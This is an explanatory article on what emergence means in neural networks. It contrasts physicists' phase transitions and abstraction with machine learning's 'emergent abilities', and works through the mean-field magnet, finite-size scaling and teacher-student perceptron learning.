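# Phase transitions and abstraction as scientific meanings of emergence in neural networks

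## What do scientists mean by emergence, and what has it meant for neural networks?

A system of many parts shows emergence when it has properties or regularities that the parts lack. Wetness, for example, is a property of water but not of a single water molecule. Philosophers have used the word since 1875, when George Henry Lewes gave it a technical sense in *Problems of Life and Mind*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* says later definitions share the idea that emergent things arise from more fundamental ones yet are novel or irreducible with respect to them. These terms are all vague, and different fields have defined them more precisely in different ways.

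In 2022, machine learning researchers began to call an ability of a large language model emergent when small models lacked it and larger ones had it, often after an abrupt rise. This use borrows terms from physics, such as phase transition, but drops most of the conditions physicists attach to them. Two of the older scientific meanings of emergence are precise enough to check on a trained network. One is the phase transition as physicists define it, a change between kinds of collective organisation that becomes mathematically singular as the system's size goes to infinity. The other is abstraction, in which a few coarse-grained variables inside a network stand in for many low-level details, and the network itself uses those variables.

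### Neural networks in brief

A neural network is a mathematical function that combines many simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes the total through a nonlinear rule. The network's adjustable numbers are called parameters. Large language models have billions of them, and they stay fixed after training. The numbers that the units output are called activations, and they change with each input.

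Training sets a network's parameters. It starts from random values, then repeatedly runs examples through the network and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. A random seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a training run, typically the starting values and the order of the examples. Runs that differ only in their seeds end with different parameters and sometimes behave differently, so a batch of them gives researchers a statistical sample.

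A transformer is a neural network that processes sequences, such as sentences split into words or pieces of words. In each layer, every position receives information from other positions, and the content of the sequence determines how much it receives from each. Most large language models are big transformers trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. A capability is a kind of task that a model can perform, and researchers measure it by the model's success on test problems.

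### What physicists and complexity scientists mean

The modern discussion goes back to the physicist Philip Anderson's *More Is Different* (1972). Anderson accepted that all matter obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that anyone could therefore start from those laws and reconstruct the universe. He argued that new properties appear at each level of complexity, and that understanding them takes research as fundamental as any other.

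His first example is a series of molecules. In ammonia, a nitrogen atom sits at the tip of a pyramid above a triangle of three hydrogen atoms. Both sides of the triangle are equivalent under quantum mechanics, and the nitrogen atom passes through to the other side and back some 30 billion times a second, so the molecule has no lasting direction. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape and twice the weight, and it flips at a tenth of the rate. Nobody had observed the still heavier phosphorus trifluoride flipping at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule of about 40 atoms keeps its handedness permanently. The same laws, which are symmetric between left and right, apply to all these molecules, but the larger ones stay in one of two mirror-image forms. Physicists call this symmetry breaking.

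*Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025; revised July 2026), a review that ranges from physics to sociology, defines emergence by novelty, meaning that the whole has a property its parts do not have. Mass does not qualify, because the mass of the whole is just the sum of the masses of the parts. McKenzie discusses twelve other traits that people associate with emergence, including discontinuity, universality and unpredictability, but leaves them out of his definition because some may be neither necessary nor sufficient for novelty. Discontinuity, for example, can occur without novelty. When water boils, its density jumps, yet liquid and gas differ only in degree, because one can be turned into the other without a jump by taking a different path through pressure and temperature. Glasses and some magnetic materials, on the other hand, acquire new properties without a discontinuity as they cool through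 a crossover, which is a smooth change.

Novelty alone is too easy a test for emergence in neural networks. No single parameter can translate French, so any network that translates French has an emergent property in this sense, but we learn very little by calling it emergent.

Other physicists set a much stricter standard. According to McKenzie, Kivelson and Kivelson (2016) claimed that emergent properties can be defined only in the thermodynamic limit, where a system's size goes to infinity while the relevant ratios, such as particles per unit of volume, stay fixed. Anderson had already leaned this way. The molecules in his example flip more and more slowly as they grow, but the flipping doesn't stop at any particular number of atoms, and he held that phase transitions become mathematically sharp only in the infinite limit. Landsman (2013) points out in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in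 Quantum Systems* that this is awkward, because in theory no finite system should break a symmetry spontaneously, yet many real materials, which are finite, do.

Taken literally, the infinite-limit definition would rule out emergence in every trained network and every magnet, because they are all finite. The usable version applies to a family of systems of increasing size and describes what a change tends towards as the systems get larger, which a measurement on a single network cannot show.

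Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, characterise emergence by how a system can be described instead of by its size. For them emergence is, at a minimum, a reorganisation of a system that makes possible a new and often shorter description. This description screens off the details underneath, meaning that once one knows the coarse-grained variables, further detail does not improve the relevant predictions. For example, a litre of water holds about 3 × 10²⁵ molecules, and a full molecular simulation would have to track the position and momentum of each. Fluid dynamics predicts the flow using only a few bulk quantities, such as density and pressure. A set of rules that uses only coarse-grained variables is an effective theory. Krakauer and colleagues state explicitly that it need not arrive abruptly.

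Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, give a similar idea a formal shape. Let $a$ be the detailed state of a system and $\Phi$ a coarse-graining, a map that groups many detailed states into fewer large-scale states. Let $E_\alpha$ carry a detailed state forward by one step of time, and let $E_\beta$ do the same for a large-scale state. The large-scale theory emerges from the detailed one if, within some domain and to some accuracy,

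$$\Phi(E_\alpha[a]) = E_\beta[\Phi(a)].$$

Letting the system run and then coarse-graining must give the same answer as coarse-graining first and then running the large-scale theory. For the Earth's orbit, one could follow every particle of the Earth for a year and then average to find its centre of mass, or average first and apply Newton's laws to a single point. Most ways of discarding information fail this test. For instance, if one keeps a particle's position but discards its momentum, one can no longer calculate where it goes next. In a network, "time" could mean either the passage of activations from layer to layer while the network handles one input, or the change of its parameters over training. Claims about abstraction usually concern the passage through layers.

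Carroll and Parola then classify cases by how the large-scale parts relate to the small ones. Type-0 emergence requires only the condition above, with no division into parts; classical mechanics emerges from quantum mechanics in this way. In Type-1, each large-scale part depends on its own group of small parts, as the Earth's position depends on the Earth's particles. In Type-2, the large-scale variables are spread over scattered small parts. Their example is a mental state, which doesn't correspond to any localised group of neurons, though the state of all the neurons together determines it. In Type-3, the large-scale theory includes something absent from the small-scale one. A variable that a network spreads across thousands of distant units would probably count as Type-2.

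Philosophers often use a simpler distinction between weak and strong emergence. David Chalmers, whom McKenzie quotes, calls a phenomenon weakly emergent if truths about it are unexpected given the low-level principles but still deducible in principle, and strongly emergent if they are not deducible even in principle. Carroll and Parola classify Types 0 to 2 as weak emergence and Type-3 as close to strong emergence. Only weak emergence is relevant to neural networks, because anyone with the parameters and the input can compute every activation and output.

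### The definition that machine learning adopted

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, trace their idea of emergence to Anderson but define it rather differently. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and they infer that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating the smaller models' performance. A typical graph plots success at a task against the model's scale, usually measured by the amount of computation used in training. Success stays near the level of random guessing until the scale reaches a threshold, then rises well above chance. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, showed this pattern on a set of short arithmetic problems, with the threshold at about 13 billion parameters.

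Wei and colleagues call such a change a phase transition, a term they take from Huberman and Hogg (1987). They use it for any dramatic change in overall behaviour that nobody would have foreseen by examining smaller systems, and their definition does not involve infinite limits.

The usage spread to later work, which Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) surveyed in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. By Krakauer and colleagues' account, most of the roughly 100 papers in the survey equate emergence with the discontinuous appearance of abilities as models or data grow. But Berti and colleagues gathered papers for their main section by searching for the phrase "emergent abilities", so the tally reflects how people use that phrase more than what they think emergence is. Krakauer and colleagues also found researchers who call an ability emergent just because nobody explicitly trained the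 model for it, whether or not it appeared suddenly.

McKenzie compares a whole with its parts, whereas Wei and colleagues compare only the outputs of a large whole and a small one. Their comparison is broad enough to include a hard disk's ability to store a two-gigabyte film, which a one-gigabyte disk lacks and a four-gigabyte disk has. Nobody would call that ability emergent, presumably because anyone could have predicted it. But whether it was predictable depends on what a forecaster measured. A forecaster who recorded only whether each disk had stored the film would have seen repeated failures and then a jump, while one who recorded capacity would have seen the jump coming.

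McKenzie writes that Wei and colleagues made the comparison with phase transitions concrete and rigorous, which is more generous than his own criteria would suggest. He also writes that researchers are struggling to find measures with clear discontinuities, and that true discontinuities exist only in the thermodynamic limit. Krakauer and colleagues are more sceptical. They doubt that the abilities of language models have clear phases, and they point out that "scale" combines many interdependent quantities, whereas a physicist would vary one, such as temperature. They have the better case on this point, because the definition of Wei and colleagues requires neither an order parameter nor a thermodynamic limit, and "phase transition" means little without those.

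### Unpredictable to whom?

Whether a property is unpredictable depends on the observer as well as the system. McKenzie separates three senses of prediction, two of which are logical and historical. Logical prediction means calculating a property of the whole solely from the parts and their interactions. Historical prediction means that someone did foresee the property. Physicists have mostly not done this, and experimenters found most new states of matter when theorists already knew the laws that the components obey. Anderson notes that physicists took 30 years to explain superconductivity after they had every law they needed, although superconductors did not change in that time.

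Dynamical prediction fails in chaotic systems, where tiny differences in the starting state grow until they make the forecast useless. The system determines how fast errors grow, but how far ahead one can predict still depends on how accurately one measured the starting state.

Wei and colleagues' definition is narrower than any of these. It says only that extending a curve of task scores fails to predict the ability. Another curve may do better. For six of their tasks, they also measured a form of loss that reflects the probability a model gives to the correct answer, and it improved steadily at scales where the task scores were still close to random. They could not use it to predict where the scores would start to rise sharply, so the choice of measure does not explain everything.

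Carroll and Parola want to replace surprise with something objective, since a person can always fail to be surprised or claim to have expected the behaviour all along. They propose using the length of the shortest computer program that carries out the coarse-graining $\Phi$. For the density of a fluid, the program is very short because it only has to count the particles in a volume and multiply by their mass. A glider is a small pattern that travels across the grid in Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which simple rules switch cells on and off, and it can hardly be defined more compactly than by listing its cells. Carroll and Parola suggest that emergent behaviour tends to strike people as unexpected when the shortest program for $\Phi$ is long. This length does not depend on anyone's expectations, though in practice it can only be approximated.

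### Five conditions and two testable meanings

Krakauer and colleagues offer a list of conditions and write that the term emergence typically applies when at least some of them hold:

1. Scaling: adding more components of a generic kind produces a new internal organisation that has a new and economical description.
2. Criticality: the system changes rapidly or discontinuously, as in a phase transition, and the new organisation lends itself to a new description.
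3. Compression: the system contains compressed representations and exploits them to represent things more faithfully or more efficiently.
4. Novel bases: the system arrives at new elementary functions, an internal "alphabet" in which it encodes regularities.
5. Generalisation: in a system that adapts, capabilities that arose from one task serve to solve different ones.

The list is stricter than "at least some" suggests, because Krakauer and colleagues hold that any claim of emergence requires a coarse-graining that shortens the description and still predicts. Even a steep rise in a benchmark score does not meet that requirement.

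The phase-transition meaning of emergence comes from criticality. To test for a phase transition, a researcher varies a control parameter, such as temperature or the amount of training data, and measures an order parameter, which tells the phases apart. The order parameter might be the magnetisation of a magnet or the overlap between a network's weights and the rule it is supposed to learn. The criticality condition is worded more loosely than a physicist would like, because a rapid change can stay smooth however large the system becomes, which makes it a crossover rather than a phase transition.

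Compression and novel bases lead to abstraction, and the evidence for them has to come from inside the network. A researcher must find a few variables that summarise many activations, check that the remaining detail adds nothing to predictions over some range of behaviour, and show that the network's later computation uses those variables. Ideally, an abstraction helps a network generalise, but generalisation is weak evidence for abstraction, since Krakauer and colleagues warn that memorised examples and shortcuts can be mistaken for it. They also question whether structure that training puts into a network should count as emergent, a doubt that applies to both phase transitions and abstraction.

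Neither meaning implies the other. Water boiling at ordinary pressure goes through a phase transition, and density, pressure and temperature describe it equally well before and after, but nothing in the water uses those variables. Similarly, a family of networks could go from poor to good agreement with a rule as the training data increased, and the change could become perfectly sharp for infinitely large networks, even if the variable that measures it existed only in the researchers' analysis. A sudden improvement may also involve neither a phase transition nor an abstraction. For example, a computer program may work only once somebody adds its final loop, and Krakauer and colleagues see nothing emergent in that.

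Abstraction can also occur without a phase transition. The usual example is Othello-GPT, a transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello. They reported that its activations contained a representation of the board, although it had never been shown one. They did not have to enlarge the model for this result, and their claim does not depend on how suddenly the representation formed. Krakauer and colleagues consider it a possible but uncertain case of emergence through compression, because another study described the supposed board model as a large "bag of heuristics". They also consider the evidence weak that the network relies on this representation to predict legal moves.

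## What distinguishes a phase transition from a sudden change?

A phase transition gets sharper as the system gets larger, and is perfectly sharp only in an infinitely large one. Many other changes look sudden on a graph but don't sharpen as the system grows. The difference is easiest to see in a model simple enough to solve completely, and physicists often start with a magnet in which every atom interacts equally with every other.

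### A magnet with one equation

This model is the mean-field Ising model, also known as the Curie-Weiss model. It contains $N$ spins, one per atom, and each spin $s_i$ is either +1 (up) or −1 (down). A pair of spins has less energy when the two agree. If $J$ is the strength of this coupling, the total energy is, apart from a constant,

$$E = -\frac{J}{2N}\Big(\sum_i s_i\Big)^2 .$$

The number of pairs grows as $N^2$, so the factor $1/N$ keeps the energy per spin roughly constant as the magnet grows. Heat disrupts agreement by jostling the spins at random. At temperature $T$, measured in units of energy, an arrangement with energy $E$ has a probability proportional to $e^{-E/T}$, so the probabilities depend on $J$ and $T$ only through the ratio $K = J/T$. $K$ is the control parameter, and cooling the magnet raises it.

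The order parameter is the magnetisation $m$, the average of all the spins. It is 0 when half the spins point up and half point down, and 1 or −1 when they all point the same way.

Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, builds the equation for $m$ from the behaviour of a single spin. A spin alone in a magnetic field of strength $h$ (relative to temperature) has an average value of $\tanh h$, where tanh is a smooth S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. In the magnet, the other spins act on each spin like a field of strength $Km$. The average of each spin is then $\tanh(Km)$, but it is also $m$ by definition, so

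$$m = \tanh(Km).$$

Zero always solves this equation. Below $K = 1$ it is the only solution. Above $K = 1$ there are two more, which are $m \approx \pm 0.17$ at $K = 1.01$ and $m \approx \pm 0.50$ at $K = 1.1$. To see why, suppose that a chance fluctuation gives the magnet a magnetisation of 0.1. At $K = 0.9$ the spins respond with an average of $\tanh(0.09)$, just under 0.09, so the magnetisation shrinks back towards 0. At $K = 1.1$ they respond with an average of $\tanh(0.11)$, almost 0.11, so the magnetisation grows until it reaches 0.50.

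*Curie-Weiss magnet* (Kochmański, Paszkiewicz and Wolski, 2013) shows that $m$ is close to $\sqrt{3(K-1)}$ just above $K = 1$. The curve's slope is infinite at $K = 1$. Raising $K$ from 1 to 1.01 takes $m$ from 0 to 0.17, and raising $K$ further to 1.1 adds only 0.33.

Flipping every spin leaves the energy unchanged, so the model is symmetric between up and down. Below $K = 1$ the state of the magnet has the same symmetry, because $m$ is 0. Above $K = 1$ the state breaks the symmetry because most of the spins end up pointing the same way, and chance or a tiny stray field determines whether they point up or down. Anderson's larger molecules break a symmetry in the same sense when they stay in one of two mirror-image forms.

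### Why a true singularity needs an infinite system

The equation for $m$ leaves out random fluctuations, and these depend on size. In a magnet of $N$ spins, the probability of a magnetisation $m$ is roughly proportional to $e^{-N\varphi(m)}$. Here $\varphi$ is the free energy per spin divided by the temperature, and it combines the energy with the number of arrangements that have magnetisation $m$. For small $m$, and apart from a constant,

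$$\varphi(m) \approx \frac{1-K}{2}\,m^2 + \frac{m^4}{12}.$$

If $K$ is below 1, this function has a single minimum at $m = 0$. If $K$ is above 1, it has a local maximum at 0 and a minimum on each side, at the two non-zero solutions of the equation.

Because $N$ multiplies $\varphi$, a larger magnet stays closer to the minima. At $K = 1.1$, a magnet of 100 spins is roughly half as likely to be at $m = 0$ as at either minimum. With 1,000 spins it is about a thousandth as likely, and with 10,000 about $10^{-29}$ times as likely. The magnet has to pass through $m = 0$ to turn over, so a small one turns over often and its magnetisation averages out to zero, while a large one almost never does. This largely answers Landsman's puzzle about how finite materials can break a symmetry. A finite magnet always turns over eventually, but for a large one the wait can be far longer than any experiment.

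Physicists define a phase transition as a point where the free energy of the whole system is singular, for example because it has a kink. The free energy, from which they can calculate most of the system's other properties, is $-T \ln Z$, where $Z$ is the sum of $e^{-E/T}$ over every possible arrangement of the spins. Kadanoff gives the standard argument that no finite magnet has such a singular point. Each term in the sum is positive and varies smoothly with temperature and field. A finite sum of such terms is also positive and smooth, so its logarithm is smooth too.

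The argument fails if the sum has infinitely many terms. Physicists took some time to agree on this. At a meeting in 1937 they could not settle whether $Z$ could account for a sharp phase transition, so the chairman, Hendrik Kramers, put the question to a vote.

Smooth curves can have a limit with a jump. Suppose, for example, $N$ spins always point the same way, as they nearly do at very low temperatures. They behave as one spin with $N$ times the strength, and their average in a field $h$ is $\tanh(Nh)$. In a field of 0.01, the average is 0.01 for one spin, 0.76 for 100 spins, and indistinguishable from 1 for 10,000. Each curve is smooth, but its slope at zero field is $N$, and as $N$ goes to infinity, the curves approach a step from −1 to 1.

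*Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (Hohm, 2026) gives the example of a bucket of water left outside in winter. The bucket holds a finite number of molecules, about $10^{25}$, so its free energy is smooth, but the change at 0°C is so steep that it is a discontinuity for all practical purposes.

### First-order and continuous transitions

The mean-field magnet has both main kinds of phase transition, depending on what the experimenter varies.

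Suppose first that $K$ stays at 1.5 while the magnetic field $h$ changes. The field adds a term $-hm$ to $\varphi$, which tilts $\varphi$ and changes the equation to $m = \tanh(Km + h)$. At zero field, the minima at $m \approx \pm 0.86$ are equally deep and the two states can coexist. As the field passes through zero, the other minimum becomes the lower one, so the equilibrium magnetisation jumps from one value to the other. Physicists call this a first-order transition.

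In practice the jump often comes late, because a minimum doesn't disappear as soon as it becomes the higher of the two. Kochmański and colleagues calculate the limiting field at which it disappears. At $K = 1.5$ this is about 0.21. If someone magnetises the magnet upwards and then slowly reverses the field, $m$ can stay positive until $h$ reaches −0.21, where it falls from 0.58 to −0.92. On the way back, $m$ can stay negative until $h$ reaches +0.21. Between those fields the state depends on the magnet's history, which is known as hysteresis. Water can similarly stay liquid below its freezing point. Random fluctuations usually make a real system jump before it reaches the limit.

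Now suppose that the field stays at zero and $K$ rises through 1. No second minimum competes with the first. The single minimum flattens out and then splits in two, and $m$ grows from zero without a jump. This is a continuous transition. At $K = 1$ the bottom of $\varphi$ is nearly flat, so the magnetisation can wander a long way from zero. The susceptibility measures this wandering:

$$\chi = N\left(\langle m^2\rangle - \langle m\rangle^2\right) = \frac{dm}{dh}.$$

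The angle brackets stand for averages over an ensemble. For a magnet, the ensemble is the set of its possible states, weighted by their probabilities. In work on neural networks, it is usually a set of separately trained networks. The second equality means that a system with large spontaneous fluctuations also responds strongly to a small push. For an infinite magnet below $K = 1$, the susceptibility is $1/(1-K)$. It is 2 at $K = 0.5$, 10 at $K = 0.9$ and 100 at $K = 0.99$, and diverges at $K = 1$.

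Hohm defines a first-order transition as a point where the first derivative of the free energy does not exist, and a second-order transition as one where the first derivative exists but the second does not. Paul Ehrenfest started this numbering, but Kadanoff notes that there turned out to be too many kinds of continuous transition for it to work, and physicists now usually distinguish only between first-order and continuous transitions.

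Symmetry helps determine which kind of transition occurs. Lev Landau wrote the free energy as a power series in the order parameter. For a magnet in zero field, the odd powers drop out because up and down are equivalent. If a system lacks this symmetry and a cubic term remains, Landau's theory has no critical point, and so no continuous transition of this kind.

Near a continuous transition, quantities follow power laws, whose powers are called critical exponents. In the mean-field magnet, $m$ grows as $(K-1)^{1/2}$ and the susceptibility as $|K-1|^{-1}$. Real materials often have different exponents. Kadanoff recounts that Johannes van der Waals knew the density jump between a liquid and its vapour shrank roughly as the one-third power of the distance from the critical point, although his theory gave one half. Mean-field theories replace the fluctuating influence of a spin's neighbours with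 an average, but near a critical point the fluctuations dominate.

Very different systems can share the same exponents, which depend mainly on the symmetry of the order parameter and the number of dimensions of space. Physicists call this universality and explained it around 1970 with the renormalisation group, a method of repeated coarse-graining. In a new kind of system, a matching exponent would therefore be much stronger evidence of a phase transition than a steep curve, but it is also much harder to obtain.

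### Crossovers

The same magnet can also change without a phase transition, in what is called a crossover. With the field held at $h = 0.1$, raising $K$ from 0.9 through 1 to 1.1 increases the magnetisation from 0.50 through 0.61 to 0.70. These values are for an infinite magnet, so adding spins would not sharpen the change. Kochmański and colleagues point out that even an arbitrarily weak field removes the critical point, because the field already favours one direction and the two phases no longer differ in kind.

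A crossover can also be steep. With a field of only 0.001, $m$ goes from about 0.01 at $K = 0.9$ to 0.51 at $K = 1.1$. On a graph, this looks almost exactly like the transition at zero field, and someone who measured a single large magnet would have trouble telling the two apart.

### Finite-size scaling

To tell a transition from a crossover, physicists measure the same kind of system at several sizes. The method is called finite-size scaling. It works because the rounding of a transition in a finite system follows rules of its own. In the mean-field magnet these come straight from the formula for $\varphi$. If we write $m = xN^{-1/4}$, the exponent in the probability becomes

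$$N\varphi = -\frac{(K-1)\sqrt{N}}{2}\,x^2 + \frac{x^4}{12}.$$

$K$ and $N$ now appear only in the combination $(K-1)\sqrt{N}$. Close to the transition, a small magnet and a larger one nearer to $K = 1$ therefore have the same distribution of $x$ if their values of $(K-1)\sqrt{N}$ are equal.

The method also needs a family of systems in which one quantity grows while everything else stays the same. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to small transformers that learn modular arithmetic. The paper presents it as a series of tests, and failing any one of them can be enough to reject the claim of a transition.

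If a sudden change is a phase transition, it should get sharper as the system grows. In the mean-field magnet, the width of the change shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the range of $K$ over which it happens is a tenth as wide for 10,000 spins as for 100. Since $m$ keeps changing sign in a small magnet, researchers usually plot its absolute value. If the curves for larger sizes start to lie on top of one another, the change is a crossover. Sharpening alone doesn't prove a transition, because the width could stop shrinking at sizes larger than anyone has measured.

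Next comes the Binder cumulant, a number that describes the shape of the distribution of $m$ but not its width:

$$U = 1 - \frac{\langle m^4\rangle}{3\langle m^2\rangle^2}.$$

In a large disordered magnet, $m$ follows a bell curve around zero, so $\langle m^4\rangle$ is three times $\langle m^2\rangle^2$ and $U$ is 0. In a large ordered magnet, $m$ is nearly always at one of two opposite values, so $\langle m^4\rangle$ equals $\langle m^2\rangle^2$ and $U$ is 2/3. At the transition, the shape of the distribution of $m$ does not depend on the magnet's size. *Crossover Scaling of Binder Cumulant* starts from a free energy with the same two terms as $\varphi$. At $K = 1$ only the fourth-power term remains, which gives $U \approx 0.27$ for every large $N$. Curves of $U$ against $K$ for different sizes therefore cross at one point, and they are steeper for larger systems.

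*Crossover Scaling of Binder Cumulant and its application in Non-reciprocal Sandpiles* (2026) also shows how to calculate $U$ away from that point by expanding around the minima of the free energy. A crossover has no crossing that stays fixed as the sizes increase. In the magnet with a fixed field, for instance, $m$ has a non-zero average at every $K$, and $U$ approaches 2/3 on both sides of $K = 1$ as the magnet grows.

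Some drift in where the curves for different system sizes cross is acceptable if the crossings converge as size increases. In the two-dimensional Ising model, where each spin interacts only with its neighbours on a square grid, physicists know the transition temperature exactly. The curves in *Computational Studies of Quantum Spin Systems* (2011) all cross very close to it and steepen towards a step. In the more complicated magnet of *1/9 Magnetization Plateau in a Classical Kagome Ising Ferromagnet* (2026), the curves for different pairs of sizes cross at different temperatures, so one has to extrapolate the crossings to infinite size.

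If the crossing marks a phase transition, the peak of the susceptibility should grow as a power of the system's size, whereas in a crossover it levels off. In the mean-field magnet at $K = 1$, the susceptibility is about 12 for 100 spins and 117 for 10,000, so it grows as $\sqrt{N}$. On a lattice with sides $L$ spins long, the peak grows as $L^{\gamma/\nu}$, where $\gamma$ is the exponent of the susceptibility and $\nu$ is the exponent of the correlation length, the distance over which the spins' fluctuations are linked.

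A short range of sizes can mislead here. *Critical Ising Model on the Periodic Cubic Lattice $(\mathbb{Z}/L\mathbb{Z})^{3}$* (2026) reports simulations of a three-dimensional magnet with sides of 4 to 10 spins. Its estimate from the growth of the susceptibility missed the accepted value, which it attributes mostly to the limited range of sizes and to corrections that matter in small systems. That magnet does have a transition, so the error was only in the estimated value.

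Worse, measurements on small systems can suggest a phase transition that does not exist. In the mean-field magnet with a field of 0.001, the susceptibility at $K = 1$ grows almost exactly as it would with no field, up to a few thousand spins. It stops growing at around 10,000 spins and settles at about 48 in the infinite limit. A researcher who stopped at 3,000 spins would have found a convincing power law and wrongly reported a phase transition.

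It makes sense to ask whether a transition is first-order or continuous only after these tests. At a first-order transition, the distribution of the order parameter $m$ has separate peaks for the coexisting states, and the dip between them deepens as the system grows. The Binder cumulant $U$ can also become negative. If a system is in an ordered state a fraction $p$ of the time and close to $m = 0$ otherwise, $U$ is roughly $1 - 1/(3p)$, which is negative when $p$ is less than a third. Both features are harder to detect in small systems, and the answer can change as sizes increase, as it did for Bi and colleagues, who left the question open.

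### No real system is infinite

All of these tests refer to a limit that no magnet or network reaches. Kadanoff therefore writes that phase transitions are in some sense "products of the human imagination", which raises the question of why anyone should look for them in a real object.

Butterfield (2011), in *Less is Different*, argues that the limit of infinite $N$ is a convenient description of something that already happens in finite systems. He takes emergence to be behaviour that is novel and robust compared with some other class of systems. In a strict sense, the novel behaviour is the singularity, which physicists can deduce only by letting $N$ go to infinity. But a weaker version appears at finite $N$, and he holds that this version is the physically real one.

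His example is a function $g_N(x)$ that equals −1 when $x$ is below $-1/N$, equals 1 when $x$ is above $1/N$, and is linear in between. Every $g_N$ is continuous, but the limit jumps at zero. The function and its limit differ only in an interval of width $2/N$, which is too small to matter for a large system. The limit seems mysterious only if one looks just at continuity, which holds for every finite $N$ and fails at infinity. The magnetisation of a cold magnet behaves in much the same way when the field passes through zero.

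Butterfield also endorses Paul Mainwood's proposal that a finite system counts as having a phase transition if its free energy becomes singular in the infinite limit. One can also require the system to be large enough to exclude cases like four spins in a square, although this threshold is vague, as the word "boil" is.

Mainwood's criterion works well for water in a kettle, where the obvious infinite limit is to keep adding molecules at the same density. It is harder to apply to a trained neural network, which has many possible infinite limits. Its makers could widen its layers and keep the data fixed, increase both in proportion, or enlarge the task. One of these limits might be singular and another might not, so we can't apply the criterion until somebody specifies what grows and what stays fixed.

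Butterfield acknowledges that most systems do not have a well-defined thermodynamic limit, that the argument for needing one is robust but not a rigorous theorem, and that some physicists have developed accounts of phase transitions without it. He also describes where a finite system stops resembling an infinite one. Very close to a continuous transition, the correlation length becomes comparable with the size of the system, and peaks that seemed to be growing toward infinity then turn out to be tall, narrow and finite.

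### Bifurcations and S-shaped curves

The equation $m = \tanh(Km)$ also describes the steady states of a single artificial neuron that repeatedly feeds its output back into itself with weight $K$ and applies tanh. When $K$ is below 1, the output decays to 0, and when $K$ is above 1, it settles at one of two non-zero values. This is a bifurcation, a change in the number or stability of the states in which an equation can settle. It is perfectly sharp even though the system has only one variable and no collection of parts.

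A bifurcation in an equation for a few averages therefore does not establish a phase transition. Kadanoff notes that the mean-field argument would give a transition even in a small magnet, where none can exist, and calls this a "grave failure" of the theory. The argument also gives a transition for a one-dimensional chain of spins that interact only with their neighbours. The real chain has none above absolute zero, however long it is, because heat always breaks the alignment somewhere and a single break disconnects the two sides. In the fully connected magnet, however, the equation becomes exact as $N$ goes to infinity, and the bifurcation does correspond to a phase transition.

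A steep S-shaped curve is even weaker evidence of a phase transition, because units that do not interact can produce one. If each of many such units responds to an input $h$ with an average of $\tanh(50h)$, their combined average climbs from −0.76 to 0.76 as $h$ goes from −0.02 to 0.02, which looks abrupt on most graphs. Adding units reduces the noise but leaves the steepness unchanged. Bi and colleagues criticise the common practice in machine learning of fitting an S-shaped curve to a single training run and declaring a transition. They write that such a fit is far from sufficient by the standards of finite-size scaling.

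The graphs of Wei and colleagues also cannot show whether the rise gets sharper with size. Finite-size scaling plots a separate curve for each system size, with the control parameter on the horizontal axis. Wei and colleagues put model scale on that axis, so each model family has only one curve.

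## Where have phase transitions in learning been derived mathematically?

Physicists and mathematicians have derived phase transitions for several neural networks, all much simpler than a working language model. The first derivations, from around 1990, were for a network with a single unit. Recent ones cover networks with several layers and networks with attention, the mechanism by which each position in a transformer draws information from other positions.

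### What a claim of a phase transition has to specify

A neural network can be taken to infinite size in more than one way, so anyone who claims a phase transition has to say what grows and what stays fixed. In *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017) let the number of weights and the number of training examples go to infinity together, while the ratio of examples to weights, the control parameter $\alpha$, stays fixed. If only the number of weights grew, $\alpha$ would go to zero and the network would have almost no data per weight to learn from.

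In mathematical derivations of phase transitions in learning, the order parameter is usually the overlap between the learned weights and the weights of the rule that produced the data.

The claim also requires an ensemble, which is a probability distribution over possible networks. *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* (Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby, 1992) assumes that training includes random noise and ends in a Gibbs distribution, in which a network with training error $E$ has a probability proportional to $e^{-E/T}$. The same kind of distribution describes a magnet at a fixed temperature, but here the temperature $T$ sets the amount of noise in training. Other researchers use a Bayesian posterior, which weights each network by its prior probability and by how well it explains the data. If the data contain no noise and all networks are equally likely beforehand, the posterior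 gives equal weight to every network that fits all the examples, as the Gibbs distribution does at zero temperature.

### Equilibrium and training time

These ensembles describe networks in equilibrium, after training has run long enough to reach it. To find an equilibrium transition, one compares ensembles trained on different amounts of data or with different amounts of noise. The number of training steps doesn't enter the calculation.

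A sudden fall in one network's loss partway through training differs from an equilibrium transition because the data stay the same and only time passes. The fall can happen because training took a long time to cross a nearly flat region of the loss, even if nothing singular happens as the amount of data varies. Conversely, an equilibrium transition need not cause any abrupt event during training, because each network could move smoothly towards whichever state its data favour. Similarly, supercooled water can stay liquid for hours and then freeze within seconds, but when it freezes does not tell us its freezing point.

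Knowing exactly how long a change takes is also not enough to tell a phase transition from a crossover. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) discusses earlier work showing that a copying mechanism forms in two stages in a simplified transformer. The stages take times proportional to $L$ and $L^2$, where $L$ is the length of the input sequence. Lavie and colleagues point out that both a phase transition and a crossover could have timescales this precise.

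### The perceptron with binary weights

The perceptron is a network with one unit, which outputs +1 or −1 according to the sign of its weighted total. In the teacher-student version, which Elizabeth Gardner and Bernard Derrida introduced in 1989, one perceptron (the teacher) labels random inputs, and another (the student) has to learn the rule from those labels. Suppose that both have $N$ weights and that every weight is either +1 or −1. If $B_i$ are the teacher's weights and $W_i$ the student's, their overlap is

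$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i W_i B_i .$$

A student chosen at random has an overlap close to 0, and a perfect copy of the teacher has an overlap of 1. When $N$ is large, the probability that they disagree about a new random input is

$$\varepsilon(R) = \frac{\arccos R}{\pi},$$

which is 50% at $R = 0$, about 25% at $R = 0.7$ and zero at $R = 1$.

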